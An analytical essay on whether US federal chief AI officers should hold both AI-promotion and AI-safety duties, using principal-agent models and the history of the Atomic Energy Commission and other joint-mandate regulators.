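# Combining promotion and safety duties in one official: evidence from regulators and agency chief AI officers

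## The two duties and the ways they can be joined

Each US federal agency must name a chief AI officer (CAIO) to lead its use of artificial intelligence and manage the risks of that use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was the first to require the post, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, and the Trump administration has kept it. The Office of Management and Budget set out the current rules in an April 2025 memorandum to the heads of all executive agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum requires the same official both to promote the adoption of AI across the agency and to ensure that the agency controls the risks of high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect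 on rights or safety.

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling once had similar duties to promote an industry and keep it safe. Governments split several of those regulators after an accident or a loss of public trust, on the theory that an agency responsible for promoting an industry will be slow to restrain it. It is less clear whether the theory is right, or whether it applies to a single official who oversees an agency's own software.

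The present administration leans towards adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the April 2025 memorandum recasts CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates", though it also gives them the job of mitigating risks from higher-impact AI. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, describe a move from "governance-led adoption" under Biden to "adoption-led governance" under Trump, and argue that CAIOs are now judged mainly on successful implementation. They base this on policy texts and the careers of 26 members of the two administrations' Chief AI Officers Councils. Those sources are good evidence of what the White House wants from CAIOs, but less so of what CAIOs do.

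Some chief AI officers may now have a different title. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", invoking an "era of super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The State Department then applied the new wording to official titles but not to legal language, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026).

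### Two duties, and two hats

A promotion duty is a legal or assigned task of encouraging the growth or use of a technology or industry. A safety duty is a legal or assigned task of preventing harm from that technology, and it must include the power to delay, limit or stop its use, because an official who can only warn is an adviser. CAIOs have some of this power. For example, only the CAIO may grant a waiver, which is a written decision exempting a particular high-impact system from one or more required safeguards. The CAIO may also revoke a waiver at any time. An agency or official that holds both a promotion duty and a safety duty has a dual mandate.

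Combining the two duties in one official is different from being dual-hatted, which means holding two posts. Most CAIOs are dual-hatted. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched the public record of 266 agencies and found 80 named CAIOs as of October 2024. Of these, 71 (89 percent) also held another senior post, most often chief information officer or chief data officer. A later count, GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*, found that top technology posts still overlapped in at least 10 of the 15 cabinet-level agencies. At the Department of Labor, Mangala Kuppa was both chief information officer and CAIO.

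An official who takes on a second role has less time for each. Taka Ariga, who was at once CAIO, chief data officer and director of enterprise data and AI at the Office of Personnel Management, told GovCIO Media & Research that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not." CAIOs at larger agencies similarly told Wang and colleagues that inquiries from Congress, oversight bodies and the press can use up the time of someone with another full-time job. Others said, however, that a small agency may not have enough AI work to fill a full-time post.

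A dual mandate creates a conflict within a single post, even when the officer has enough time for the work. If an agency makes its overstretched CAIO full-time, the officer has the hours to review a risky system properly but still has to answer for the agency's pace of adoption while deciding whether that system should wait. An official could also hold two posts, say in privacy and in records security, without any promotion duty. Holding two posts and having a dual mandate can also reinforce each other, since a chief information officer who answers for delivering new systems has a further reason to want AI in use.

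### Four levels of joining

The duties can meet in one statute, one ministry, one agency or one person, and the differences between these are large.

The loosest way to join the two duties is to put them in the same statute. Congress did this in the AI in Government Act of 2020 but gave much of the work to different bodies. The act set up a centre in the General Services Administration to help agencies adopt AI, and it required the Office of Management and Budget to issue guidance that covers civil liberties and bias. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 similarly created one agency to regulate nuclear power and another to help it expand.

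The two duties can be joined at the level of the ministry, under one political head. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was a separate regulator, but it sat inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Carrigan recounts in *Structured to Fail?* that, after the 2011 Fukushima meltdown, critics blamed this position for the regulator's weakness.

In the best-known American cases, a single agency had both duties. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and was also responsible for its safety. The Minerals Management Service leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected revenue from them and regulated their drilling. Even within one agency, different people may do the two jobs. Most staff of a large agency never have to weigh one duty against the other, and only senior officials deal with both.

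A CAIO has no such distance. The weighing happens in one head, and often about one system at a time.

If one person holds both duties, so do that person's agency and the department above it, but an agency or department can hold both without any one person doing so. "Split" has therefore meant several things in past reforms. After the Gulf oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department put offshore safety and energy development into separate bureaus, both still within Interior. Japan went further and moved nuclear oversight to the Environment Ministry. Congress made a much milder change at the Federal Reserve after the financial crisis, leaving bank supervision and monetary policy in the same institution but creating a vice chairman to take charge of supervision. All of these are forms of structural separation, a term that covers any arrangement assigning the two duties to different people or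 bodies, down to a separate reviewer inside one office.

*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulation, found that most of the historical evidence concerns agencies. Carrigan and Poole think the lessons apply generally to other levels of administration. That seems reasonable for ministries and divisions but more doubtful for a single officer, because the leading explanation of why joined duties do harm, goal ambiguity, is about workforces. Staff who are unsure which of the agency's purposes comes first waste effort working out their priorities, and two employees may decide the same case differently.

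A CAIO's office is usually too small for confusion across a large staff to be the main worry. Wang and colleagues found that most agencies made no specific request for AI money in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, those that did asked for an average of about $270,000 for the CAIO's staff and operations, enough to pay for a handful of people at most.

Agencies can separate two missions in ways that one official cannot. Managers can give each mission its own division or building, hire different professions for each, or even run separate computer systems. The agency record could therefore understate the trouble with a joined CAIO post, where the duties can't be separated in these ways. It could also overstate the trouble, because the post has few staff who could be confused by having two missions. The record gives reason for concern and a list of things to check, but it doesn't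 show how large the effect would be.

### Regulating others and controlling one's own use

The second difference between the regulators and agency chief AI officers (CAIOs) is what they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors that other organisations own. It also buys AI for its own use, and Denford and colleagues put its AI contracts at $890,000. Under the federal rules, its CAIO is responsible for the AI it buys but not for the reactors.

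The Office of Management and Budget made this distinction explicit. Its memorandum does not govern how agencies make law or policy for AI outside government, or how they assess an AI product whose maker is the target of an enforcement action. In the memorandum's example, the rules do not apply when an agency examines an AI tool to find out whether the tool breaks the law, but they do apply when the agency uses the same tool to investigate someone else.

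When a regulator refuses permission, the refusal first affects a company outside government. Critics of regulators that hold both duties therefore look for pressure from industry. After the Gulf spill, President Obama spoke of "a scandalously close relationship" between the oil companies and their regulator. A CAIO's refusal affects colleagues and may delay a programme wanted by the agency head, whom the CAIO serves as senior adviser on AI. Vendors also have an interest in the outcome, but the most immediate pressure comes from within the agency.

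Taking away the CAIO's promotion duty would remove only one source of pressure to adopt AI. An agency gains directly from a tool that clears its backlog or cuts its costs, so its managers would still push for adoption. A nuclear regulator that loses its promotion duty is in a better position, because it no longer has any stake of its own in whether the reactor runs.

Outsiders also have fewer grounds for holding a CAIO to account. The memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a person harmed by an agency's algorithm has to rely on other law for protection. But a CAIO, as an insider, can usually see more than a regulator can, including the staff who use the system, the cases it handles and the complaints. This access is more limited for purchased AI. An agency may have no access to a vendor's model or source code, in which case the rules let it test the product by querying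 it and observing the outputs. CAIOs are more like risk officers in banks and data protection officers in companies, who also check their own employers, than like nuclear regulators.

### What would count as evidence

Accident inquiries give the richest detail because investigators can question staff, read correspondence and trace a decision to the people who made it. But investigators can also settle on a structural explanation too quickly. The Interior Department announced the break-up of the Minerals Management Service about a month after the Gulf spill began, well before anyone had studied how the agency's missions affected one another. Carrigan notes that such reforms prove only that policymakers believed in the structural cause, or found reorganisation a workable answer to public anger. That anger matters in its own right. Carrigan and Poole observe that a visible conflict of goals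 can damage an agency's credibility whether or not it caused the failure, so claims about lost trust and claims about reduced safety need separate evidence.

A deeper problem with learning from disasters alone is that a dual mandate can look like the cause even when it made no difference to the odds. Suppose that 80 of 100 regulators have a dual mandate and 20 do not, and that one in twenty of each group suffers a disaster. Anyone who studies only the five disasters will find a dual mandate in four of them. The more common dual mandates are, the more misleading this becomes, and Carrigan and Poole judge that almost every ministry has some mandate that competes with its regulatory work. Finding one there after an accident is therefore weak evidence that it was the cause. The missing evidence is on agencies that held both duties and had no disaster, and on agencies that had only a safety duty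 and failed anyway.

Comparing the same agency before and after a split partly solves this problem, since the industry and much of the staff stay the same. But splits tend to follow a crisis, and a crisis also brings new money, new leaders and closer attention from legislators, any of which could improve safety without the split. Accident counts are also a poor measure. If a regulator could expect one grave accident in thirty years, the chance of having none in the ten years after a reorganisation that changed nothing would still be about seven in ten. Inspections, penalties and the handling of known hazards are better measures because they occur more often.

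Carrigan found that multiple-purpose regulators, his term for agencies that run at least one regulatory and at least one non-regulatory programme, generally did worse than other agencies at achieving their goals. This is stronger evidence than a list of disasters because the comparison includes agencies that never made the news. But legislators do not assign missions at random, so the agencies with mixed tasks may have harder ones. The category is also wider than agencies with a dual mandate, since it includes the Internal Revenue Service, whose tax collection promotes no technology or industry.

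CAIOs offer a fourth kind of evidence that the older cases mostly lack, a running record of individual decisions. A CAIO who grants a waiver must base it on a risk assessment of that system in its context and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary of its waivers with the justification for each, or state publicly that it has no active waivers. Agencies must do the same when they decide that a system in a category presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. The two duties conflict in these decisions, so the record comes close to showing which one took priority.

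The number of waivers a chief AI officer (CAIO) grants is hard to interpret. The rules allow a waiver if meeting the requirement would raise overall risks to safety or rights, or if it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. A CAIO who grants a waiver on the first ground may be carrying out the safety duty. A count of zero is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a strict CAIO or from an agency that rarely labels anything high-impact and so has nothing to waive. Waivers therefore have to be compared with the agency's full inventory of AI systems. Small pilots are exempt from the safeguards once the CAIO certifies them, and agencies don't have to publish summaries of those certifications. Waiver counts also miss cases where a CAIO persuades a programme office not to go ahead with a bad system.

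## Why joining the duties could weaken safety, and why it could help

Safety may suffer even when a chief AI officer is honest, works hard and cares about both duties, because employers can measure and reward some kinds of work much more easily than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard economic model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They start from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents expect teachers to put more effort into the basic skills that tests measure and less into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

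A CAIO's two duties differ in the same way, because an agency can count the AI systems it has put into use but not the harms its CAIO prevented.

### Effort and measurement

In the model, an employer gives one person several tasks. The employer cannot observe effort, only an imperfect measure of the results of each task, and pays a fixed sum plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. If each measure equals effort plus a random error, the best reward rates are

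b = (I + rCΣ)⁻¹B

where:

- b is the list of reward rates, one for each task.
- B is the list of benefits to the employer from one more unit of effort on each task.
- r is the worker's aversion to risk.
- Σ is the matrix of measurement errors. Its diagonal entries are the variances, so a larger entry means a noisier measure. Its other entries are zero if the errors are independent.
- C is the matrix of effort costs. Its diagonal entries give the rate at which each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. Its off-diagonal entries give the effect of work on one task on the difficulty of the other.
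- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse.

The worker raises effort on each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. If costs are quadratic, this gives efforts of C⁻¹b. In the model, rewards are weaker for tasks with noisy measures, because noise makes the worker's income depend partly on luck, and a cautious worker wants extra pay for that risk.

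An example with invented numbers shows the pattern that arises when one official handles both promotion and safety. Let r = 1, and let the employer value the two tasks equally, so that B = (1, 1). The measurement variance is 0.2 for promotion and 2 for safety. C has 1 on the diagonal and k off it. Work on one task makes the other harder if k is positive and easier if k is negative.

| Arrangement | Reward for promotion | Reward for safety | Promotion effort | Safety effort |
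|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate officials | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| One official, k = 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| One official, k = −0.3 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 1.23 | 0.72 |

A separate safety official has a reward rate of 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33, and supplies 0.33 units of effort. For one official with k = 0.3, the matrix I + rCΣ has the rows (1.2, 0.6) and (0.06, 3), and multiplying its inverse by B gives reward rates of 0.67 and 0.32. That official's safety effort is (0.32 − 0.3 × 0.67)/(1 − 0.09), or about 0.13, which is well under half of what the separate official supplies.

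The reward for safety hardly changes from row to row, but safety work becomes harder or easier for someone who also does promotion. When the tasks compete, the employer anticipates the harm to safety and cuts the reward for promotion from 0.83 to 0.67, but this only partly protects safety. At k = 0.6 safety effort falls to zero, even though the employer still values the two tasks equally. At k = 0 a single official does exactly as much of each task as two separate officials would. In this example, then, joining the duties harms safety when k is positive and helps it when k is negative.

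For a CAIO, k could be high or low. Limited time raises it, since an hour spent persuading a programme office to adopt a tool is an hour not spent testing one. So does the awkwardness of encouraging colleagues in one meeting and stopping them in the next. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), attributes much of the trouble in agencies with several missions to conflicting stances of this kind towards the same people or firms. But some work serves both duties, which lowers k. A good test of a benefits-processing tool shows how much time it saves and which claimants it wrongly rejects, and a full inventory of an agency's systems makes it easier both to spread them and to check them.

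A common defence of joint duties is that safety and adoption go together because people use systems they trust. This is a claim about benefits to the employer, so it matters less in the model than it seems to. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the formula includes interactions in the worker's costs but not in the employer's benefits. Trust may make safety more valuable to the agency without making the CAIO's safety work easier to do or measure.

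Holmstrom and Milgrom offer several remedies besides splitting a job. An employer can weaken the reward for the easily measured task, in some cases even paying a flat wage. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would hurry, and the homeowner can't easily measure care. A flat wage works in their model because they assume that people will do some work without extra pay and will divide it as the employer asks. An employer can also restrict what the worker may do. On this view, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, which is a point in favour of binding safeguards for high-impact AI.

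Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. This result comes from a version of their model in which every task competes with every other for the worker's attention, so it directly supports a separate safety official only if promotion and safety compete in that way. Whether they do is the most important question about k. Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that some tasks, such as producing output and maintaining its quality, cannot always be separated.

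### Why agencies neglect secondary goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies this reasoning to federal agencies. He argues that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with what they see as their main goal. His leading example is the US Forest Service, which must manage the same land for timber, grazing, recreation and wildlife protection. Some observers accuse it of putting timber first.

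The argument applies even to an agency that wants exactly what Congress wants, with no corruption or industry control. Congress can't be sure the agency shares its goals, so it has to monitor and reward performance, and the agency then shifts its effort toward the measurable goals. If Biber is right, appointing people of good character will not solve the problem. A clear ranking of goals will not settle every conflict either. For instance, the law puts conservation ahead of tourism in the national parks, but the Park Service still has to decide how many roads and visitors are too many.

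Biber accepts that an agency has some reason to improve how it measures the neglected goal, but doubts that it often will. Some goals are hard to measure for technical reasons (rare species, for example, are hard to find), and others depend too much on values to be measured neutrally. Agencies also recruit people who believe in the main mission and may see little point in better measuring a goal that slows it down.

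How far this applies to government is debatable. Private firms can adjust pay finely, while civil service rules limit dismissal, demotion and pay cuts. Officials on fixed salaries should therefore feel the incentives in the multitask model less strongly. Biber answers that Congress and the president have other tools, including budgets, hostile hearings and the removal of political appointees. These tools are imprecise and take up politicians' time, but they may be strong enough to create similar incentives for a CAIO who is a political appointee or hopes to become one.

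Biber is cautious about splitting agencies because their goals are often too entangled to separate. He describes two alternatives that keep the joint agency but have a second agency monitor it. In the weaker form, the second agency tries to persuade the joint agency by commenting on its decisions. In the stronger form, it can block them. The Fish and Wildlife Service has this blocking power when it reviews whether other agencies' projects would drive an endangered species to extinction. The stronger form better protects the goal the joint agency neglects, but it brings more litigation and delay.

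### Two opposed officials or one neutral one

The multitask model is about effort in general, while Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) is about gathering evidence. It concludes that two partisans can be better than one impartial investigator.

Suppose an agency head must decide what to do with a small pilot of an AI tool. There may be evidence that the tool works well, and separate evidence that it does harm. The head should expand the tool if only evidence of benefit turns up, withdraw it if only evidence of harm does, and leave the pilot as it is if both or neither turn up. Looking for either kind of evidence takes effort, and the head can reward the people who look only according to the decision that follows.

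It is hard to motivate one neutral official to look for evidence on both sides. If the head rewards the official when the pilot changes, the official will stop looking after finding the first piece of evidence, because evidence on the other side would cancel it and leave the pilot unchanged. If the head rewards the official when the pilot stays the same, the official can earn the reward by doing nothing. A thorough search that finds strong evidence on both sides leads to the same decision as no search, so any reward based on the decision would be the same in both cases.

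Giving the duties to two officials with opposing goals avoids this problem. The promoter gains if the agency expands its use of the tool, so they look for evidence that it works, while the safety official gains if the agency withdraws it, so they look for evidence of harm. Neither has to be fair, because each has an incentive to find what the other leaves out.

This argument matters for CAIOs because programme managers and vendors already push for adoption. If the CAIO shares their goal, no one's success depends on making the case against a tool. A separate safety official would fill that role.

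However, the argument holds only if someone above both officials listens to both, and if the two sides have similar resources. A busy agency head may simply side with the official who brings good news. Much of the difficulty also goes away if the head can judge the quality of the investigation itself, because a neutral official could then earn credit for a thorough search. *Partisan Advocates*, an extension of the theory, allows rewards to depend on the information an official provides, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. But partisans shade their advice to sway the person deciding. *A Theory of Advocates* finds that repeated dealings between an advocate and a planner reduce this temptation, because the planner learns how accurate the advocate has been. An agency head could learn this about a safety official by seeing dozens of AI proposals a year, but probably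 not by seeing two.

### The case for one official

The usual argument for keeping duties together is that knowledge gained from one helps with the other. When Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve in 2010, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and former chairman Paul Volcker defended combining it with monetary policy. Carrigan recounts that they stressed the expertise the Fed had built up, while other defenders added that close contact with banks gave it useful data for setting interest rates. Opponents replied that the Fed might set interest rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own failures in supervising them.

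Carrigan and Poole add that a combined agency can avoid duplicating work. For a small federal agency, this may be reason enough to combine the duties, since it may not have two people who understand machine learning well enough to do the two jobs.

A CAIO can also offer colleagues help with buying data or finding a vendor, which gives a programme office a reason to call at the start, when the design is still easy to change. Colleagues have less reason to approach an official who can only refuse. They may bring that person a project after they have signed the contract, or describe it in a way that avoids review. A safety official who first hears of a system when it is already deciding cases has lost most of the power to shape it, even with full authority to stop it.

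This argument is plausible, but it supports joint duties only where the agency has no other way to guarantee the safety official access to projects. A rule that no project may receive money until that official has seen the plan would guarantee early access without adding a promotion duty. Expertise is harder to supply by rule, because people learn how a system works largely by helping to build or buy it. A reviewer who never does either will depend on what the builders choose to explain.

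Separation can also make the promoter less careful about safety, because someone with no safety duty has less reason to notice a hazard and may assume that the safety office will catch it. Lee (2019), a law professor, argues that giving agencies a single core mission has significant drawbacks, and that an agency that puts its core mission first will pay selective attention to problems. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that ranking missions, or separating them within an organisation, can lead to neglected goals or poor coordination.

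### Coordination against ambiguity

Carrigan built a formal model to weigh these gains against goal ambiguity. He assumes that the agency tries to do what its political overseer wants, so any difference between joining and splitting the duties comes from what each side knows rather than from disloyalty.

A politician has two goals, for example preventing a large oil spill and collecting a target amount of tax from oil companies. She can give both goals to one agency or split them between two. Achieving both is worth 1 + δ to her, preventing only the spill is worth α, meeting only the tax target is worth 1 − α, and achieving neither is worth nothing. A single budget of 1 has to cover both goals.

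Outside conditions, such as oil prices or new drilling methods, determine whether spending money on a goal can help achieve it. In the basic set-up, each goal is achievable half the time. When it is, the chance of success equals the share of the budget spent on it. The agencies can observe these conditions, but the politician cannot.

Two separate agencies have clear instructions but fixed budgets. Each sees only the conditions for its own goal and cannot move money to the other. A joint agency sees the conditions for both goals and can move the whole budget to whichever is within reach. But it doesn't know α for certain. It has a belief about which goal the politician values more, with confidence c between one half and one. When both goals are within reach, an unsure agency hedges by dividing the money too evenly.

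Suppose, for example, that the politician puts spill prevention first, with α = 0.75 and δ = 2, and that the joint agency guesses this correctly but with only 60 percent confidence. If the conditions for the two goals are unrelated, the joint agency is worth about 0.50 to her and two agencies about 0.41. If the conditions always coincide, shifting money no longer helps, and two agencies are worth slightly more, at 0.52 against 0.51. Carrigan proves more generally that the gain from coordination grows with the value of achieving both goals together and is greatest when conditions affect the two goals in unrelated ways.

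A later version, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), concludes that coordination matters most when ambiguity does most harm. That conclusion depends on measuring the harm against what two agencies would achieve. In the example, the direct loss from the joint agency's uncertainty is small, about 0.005 when conditions are unrelated and 0.01 when they coincide, because the agency's guess about priorities matters only when both goals are within reach.

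The model measures what is good for the politician, which may not be what is safest. In the example with unrelated conditions, the chance of preventing a spill is about 38 percent under either arrangement, and nearly all the gain from joining goes to tax collection. If the politician puts tax collection first instead, and the agency again guesses correctly, two agencies prevent a spill about 13 percent of the time and a joint agency about 37 percent. This is because the separate safety agency has a small fixed budget, while the joint agency moves everything to safety whenever tax collection is hopeless. So joining helps safety most when the overseer ranks safety second, but only if the agency moves the money, and both Biber's argument and the multitask model give reasons to doubt that it will.

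Carrigan's version of ambiguity also fits a single official better than the usual account of confused staff, because even a CAIO with no staff can be unsure how much delay the White House or the agency head will accept for the sake of safety. In Carrigan's model, doubt is useful when an agency is wrong about what its overseer wants, because an unsure agency pursues the wrong priority less aggressively.

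### What the cases can test

All of these theories allow a joint agency to fail at safety, so telling them apart takes details of how the agency failed, beyond the fact that it did.

If the multitask model and Biber are right, an agency with both duties should neglect safety even without bribery or close friendships with industry, especially safety work whose results are hard to see. Production targets should have a large effect, so relaxing them should help even if the agency isn't split. A new safety-only regulator should do more of the work that competed with promotion, but it should do no better, and perhaps worse, on work that drew on the promoters' knowledge. It may also start neglecting the safety goals that are hardest to measure.

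*Advocates* is about the information that reaches decision-makers. On its account, a joint agency should typically fail because nobody had a reason to ask an important question. Splitting the agency should bring more unwelcome evidence to the top and lead to more open disagreement. If investigators find that the joint agency had the evidence and its leaders overruled it, a second advocate might have made little difference.

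Carrigan's model implies that a joint agency's priorities should follow those of the politicians above it, and that poor coordination should appear after a split. Carrigan thinks offshore drilling broadly fits the first prediction. The best case for comparing this model with the multitask model would be an agency that loses its promotion duty while the same politicians still want growth first. The multitask model predicts more safety effort wherever the two tasks had competed. In Carrigan's model, the politicians would give the new regulator a small budget, and safety could get worse.

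## The Atomic Energy Commission and the regulator that replaced it

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety from 1954 until January 1975. Congress then gave the safety duty to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the promotion duty to an energy research agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. The reactors, their owners and much of the regulatory staff stayed the same, so the change is one of the better tests of how separating the two duties affects regulation.

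### Three duties in one law

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run what was then almost entirely a weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and gave the agency three duties: to keep making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. American officials were in a hurry to develop civilian reactors mainly because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States and damage its prestige, rather than because they wanted the electricity (Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, 2010).

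The AEC gave safety regulation less attention than its other duties. It devoted most of its effort and money to weapons and promotion, according to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992). It depended on private companies to build nuclear plants, but they hesitated because of the cost and the risk of an accident. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for both houses of Congress, was impatient for plants to be built. A 1956 bill that would have required the AEC to build six pilot plants itself narrowly failed.

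The AEC therefore needed volunteers, and strict rules might scare them away. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Many of his colleagues agreed. As promoters, they also had a reason to care about safety, because one bad accident could set the industry back years.

A company needed a construction permit and then an operating licence from the AEC. The agency would grant the permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public, and the licence once the finished plant met all the safety requirements. The AEC's regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts, each reviewed the application before the commissioners decided. Engineers had too little experience with power reactors to write general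 standards for every part of one, so much depended on judgement.

### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was a fast breeder, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications.

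When the application arrived, the AEC had to rule on a project it had already chosen to promote. In 1955 it had invited companies to propose demonstration reactors, offering research help and free use of government-owned fuel for seven years. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) lists the Detroit breeder among the first proposals the AEC accepted, and adds that the agency wanted the programme to succeed.

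In an internal report, the safeguards committee told the commissioners that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could operate at the site without endangering the public. It doubted that the company could settle the open questions in time for its planned operating licence, and it urged the AEC to run more experiments on breeder reactors.

The dispute became public by accident in June 1956. A congressman accused the company of having no intention of building anything. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although the agency was still considering whether to grant the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray disclosed the committee's conclusions while arguing for more research money. The Joint Committee asked for the report, but the AEC offered it only on condition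 that it stay confidential, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

The regulatory staff was more hopeful than the safeguards committee because the company had agreed to run tests that would answer the committee's questions. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional" to show that the company would have to resolve the doubts before it could operate the plant. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program."

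Members of the Joint Committee were furious, partly over safety and partly because the AEC had withheld information from them. The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, ordered a study of whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. Its staff advised against a split for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. This argument from expertise was strong in 1956 because nearly everyone who understood reactors worked on developing them.

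Anderson instead proposed giving the safeguards committee a permanent legal basis, publishing its reports on licence applications, and holding a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted. The bill would bring in investors by adding $500 million of government accident insurance to the $60 million per reactor that private insurers would offer. Congress passed the package in 1957 as the Price-Anderson Act.

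Several labour unions, led by the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit. The AEC held a hearing and upheld its own decision in 1959. A federal appeals court set the permit aside in 1960, but the Supreme Court restored it by seven votes to two in June 1961, ruling that the 1954 act allowed the AEC to put off a definite finding on safety until the operating licence. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would favour letting it run. The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked coolant and part of the fuel melted, but no one outside the plant was harmed. The plant closed for good in 1972.

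The safeguards committee found safety problems, and the commissioners read its findings and went ahead. The case therefore doesn't fit the theory that joint agencies fail because nobody looks for bad news. Walker and Wellock's explanation is closer to Biber's account of neglected goals. AEC officials thought promotion was more urgent than safety, though not more important. A new reactor was a visible sign of progress, while safety was a matter of judgement, and officials found it easier to assume that someone would answer the safety questions than that someone would build the reactors.

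But Congress was also pressing the AEC to move quickly, so the decision fits Carrigan's view that a joint agency follows the priorities of the politicians above it. A separate regulator under the same pressure might have issued the same permit. The explanation also comes from Mazuzan and Walker (1984), historians employed by the NRC, the agency that replaced the AEC. They state in *Controlling the Atom* that the NRC did not restrict their access or conclusions, and the votes and testimony in this case are on record.

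### Separating the duties inside the agency

In March 1961, three months before the Supreme Court's ruling, the AEC separated its promotion and safety duties internally. The regulatory staff had reported to the general manager, who ran the agency's daily operations, including reactor development. They now reported to a director of regulation, Harold Price, who answered directly to the five commissioners. The general manager could no longer overrule the regulatory staff or decide their careers.

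The change left the dual mandate with the same five commissioners, who still set the goals for both sides and made the final decision on contested licences. Critics also pointed out that the general manager's side kept the budget for experiments on reactor safety, so the regulators had to ask the developers to pay for tests that might embarrass them.

This arrangement did damage in the dispute over emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. Early power reactors were small enough that engineers expected the containment building to hold the molten fuel. By the mid-1960s, utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and neither the AEC nor the safeguards committee could be sure that containment would hold. The AEC came to rely on emergency systems designed to flood the core with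 water before it could melt.

The AEC had little proof that emergency cooling systems would work. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, considered water-cooled reactors a mature technology and put most of the money into breeders. The safeguards committee and the regulatory staff repeatedly asked for more research on emergency cooling and got little. In tests on a small model in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of the water flowed out through the simulated break. The tests showed that the AEC could not be confident in the calculations behind its licences, though they didn't prove that the systems would fail in a real reactor, which differed from the model in important ways.

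In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling systems that let reactor licensing continue. Two of its regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised that too little was known about the systems to rely on them when licensing new plants, but their superiors disagreed. The wider public learned the extent of the doubts only at a hearing on the rules that began in January 1972 and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Lawyers and scientists working for environmental groups, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, cross-examined AEC staff and researchers from the agency's laboratories, several of whom said they had little confidence in the interim rules. The final rules, issued in December 1973, lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and tightened other limits.

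The theory of opposed advocates fits this case much better than the Detroit one. Nobody on the development side gained by commissioning an experiment that might stop licences, and the internal doubts became public only when outsiders with the opposite interest exposed them. The commissioners seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In 1973 AEC chairman Dixy Lee Ray moved safety research out of Shaw's division and into a new one, and Shaw resigned. The move came twelve years after the AEC's internal separation, and even then the AEC did not put the research under the regulators.

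### Why Congress split the agency

In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's procedures for considering the environmental effects of reactors did not meet the law's requirements. Critics had also attacked its rules on radiation and on where companies could build reactors. The NRC's *Our History* attributes the decision to abolish the agency to the strength of these attacks, and adds that both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted one agency to promote it and another to regulate it.

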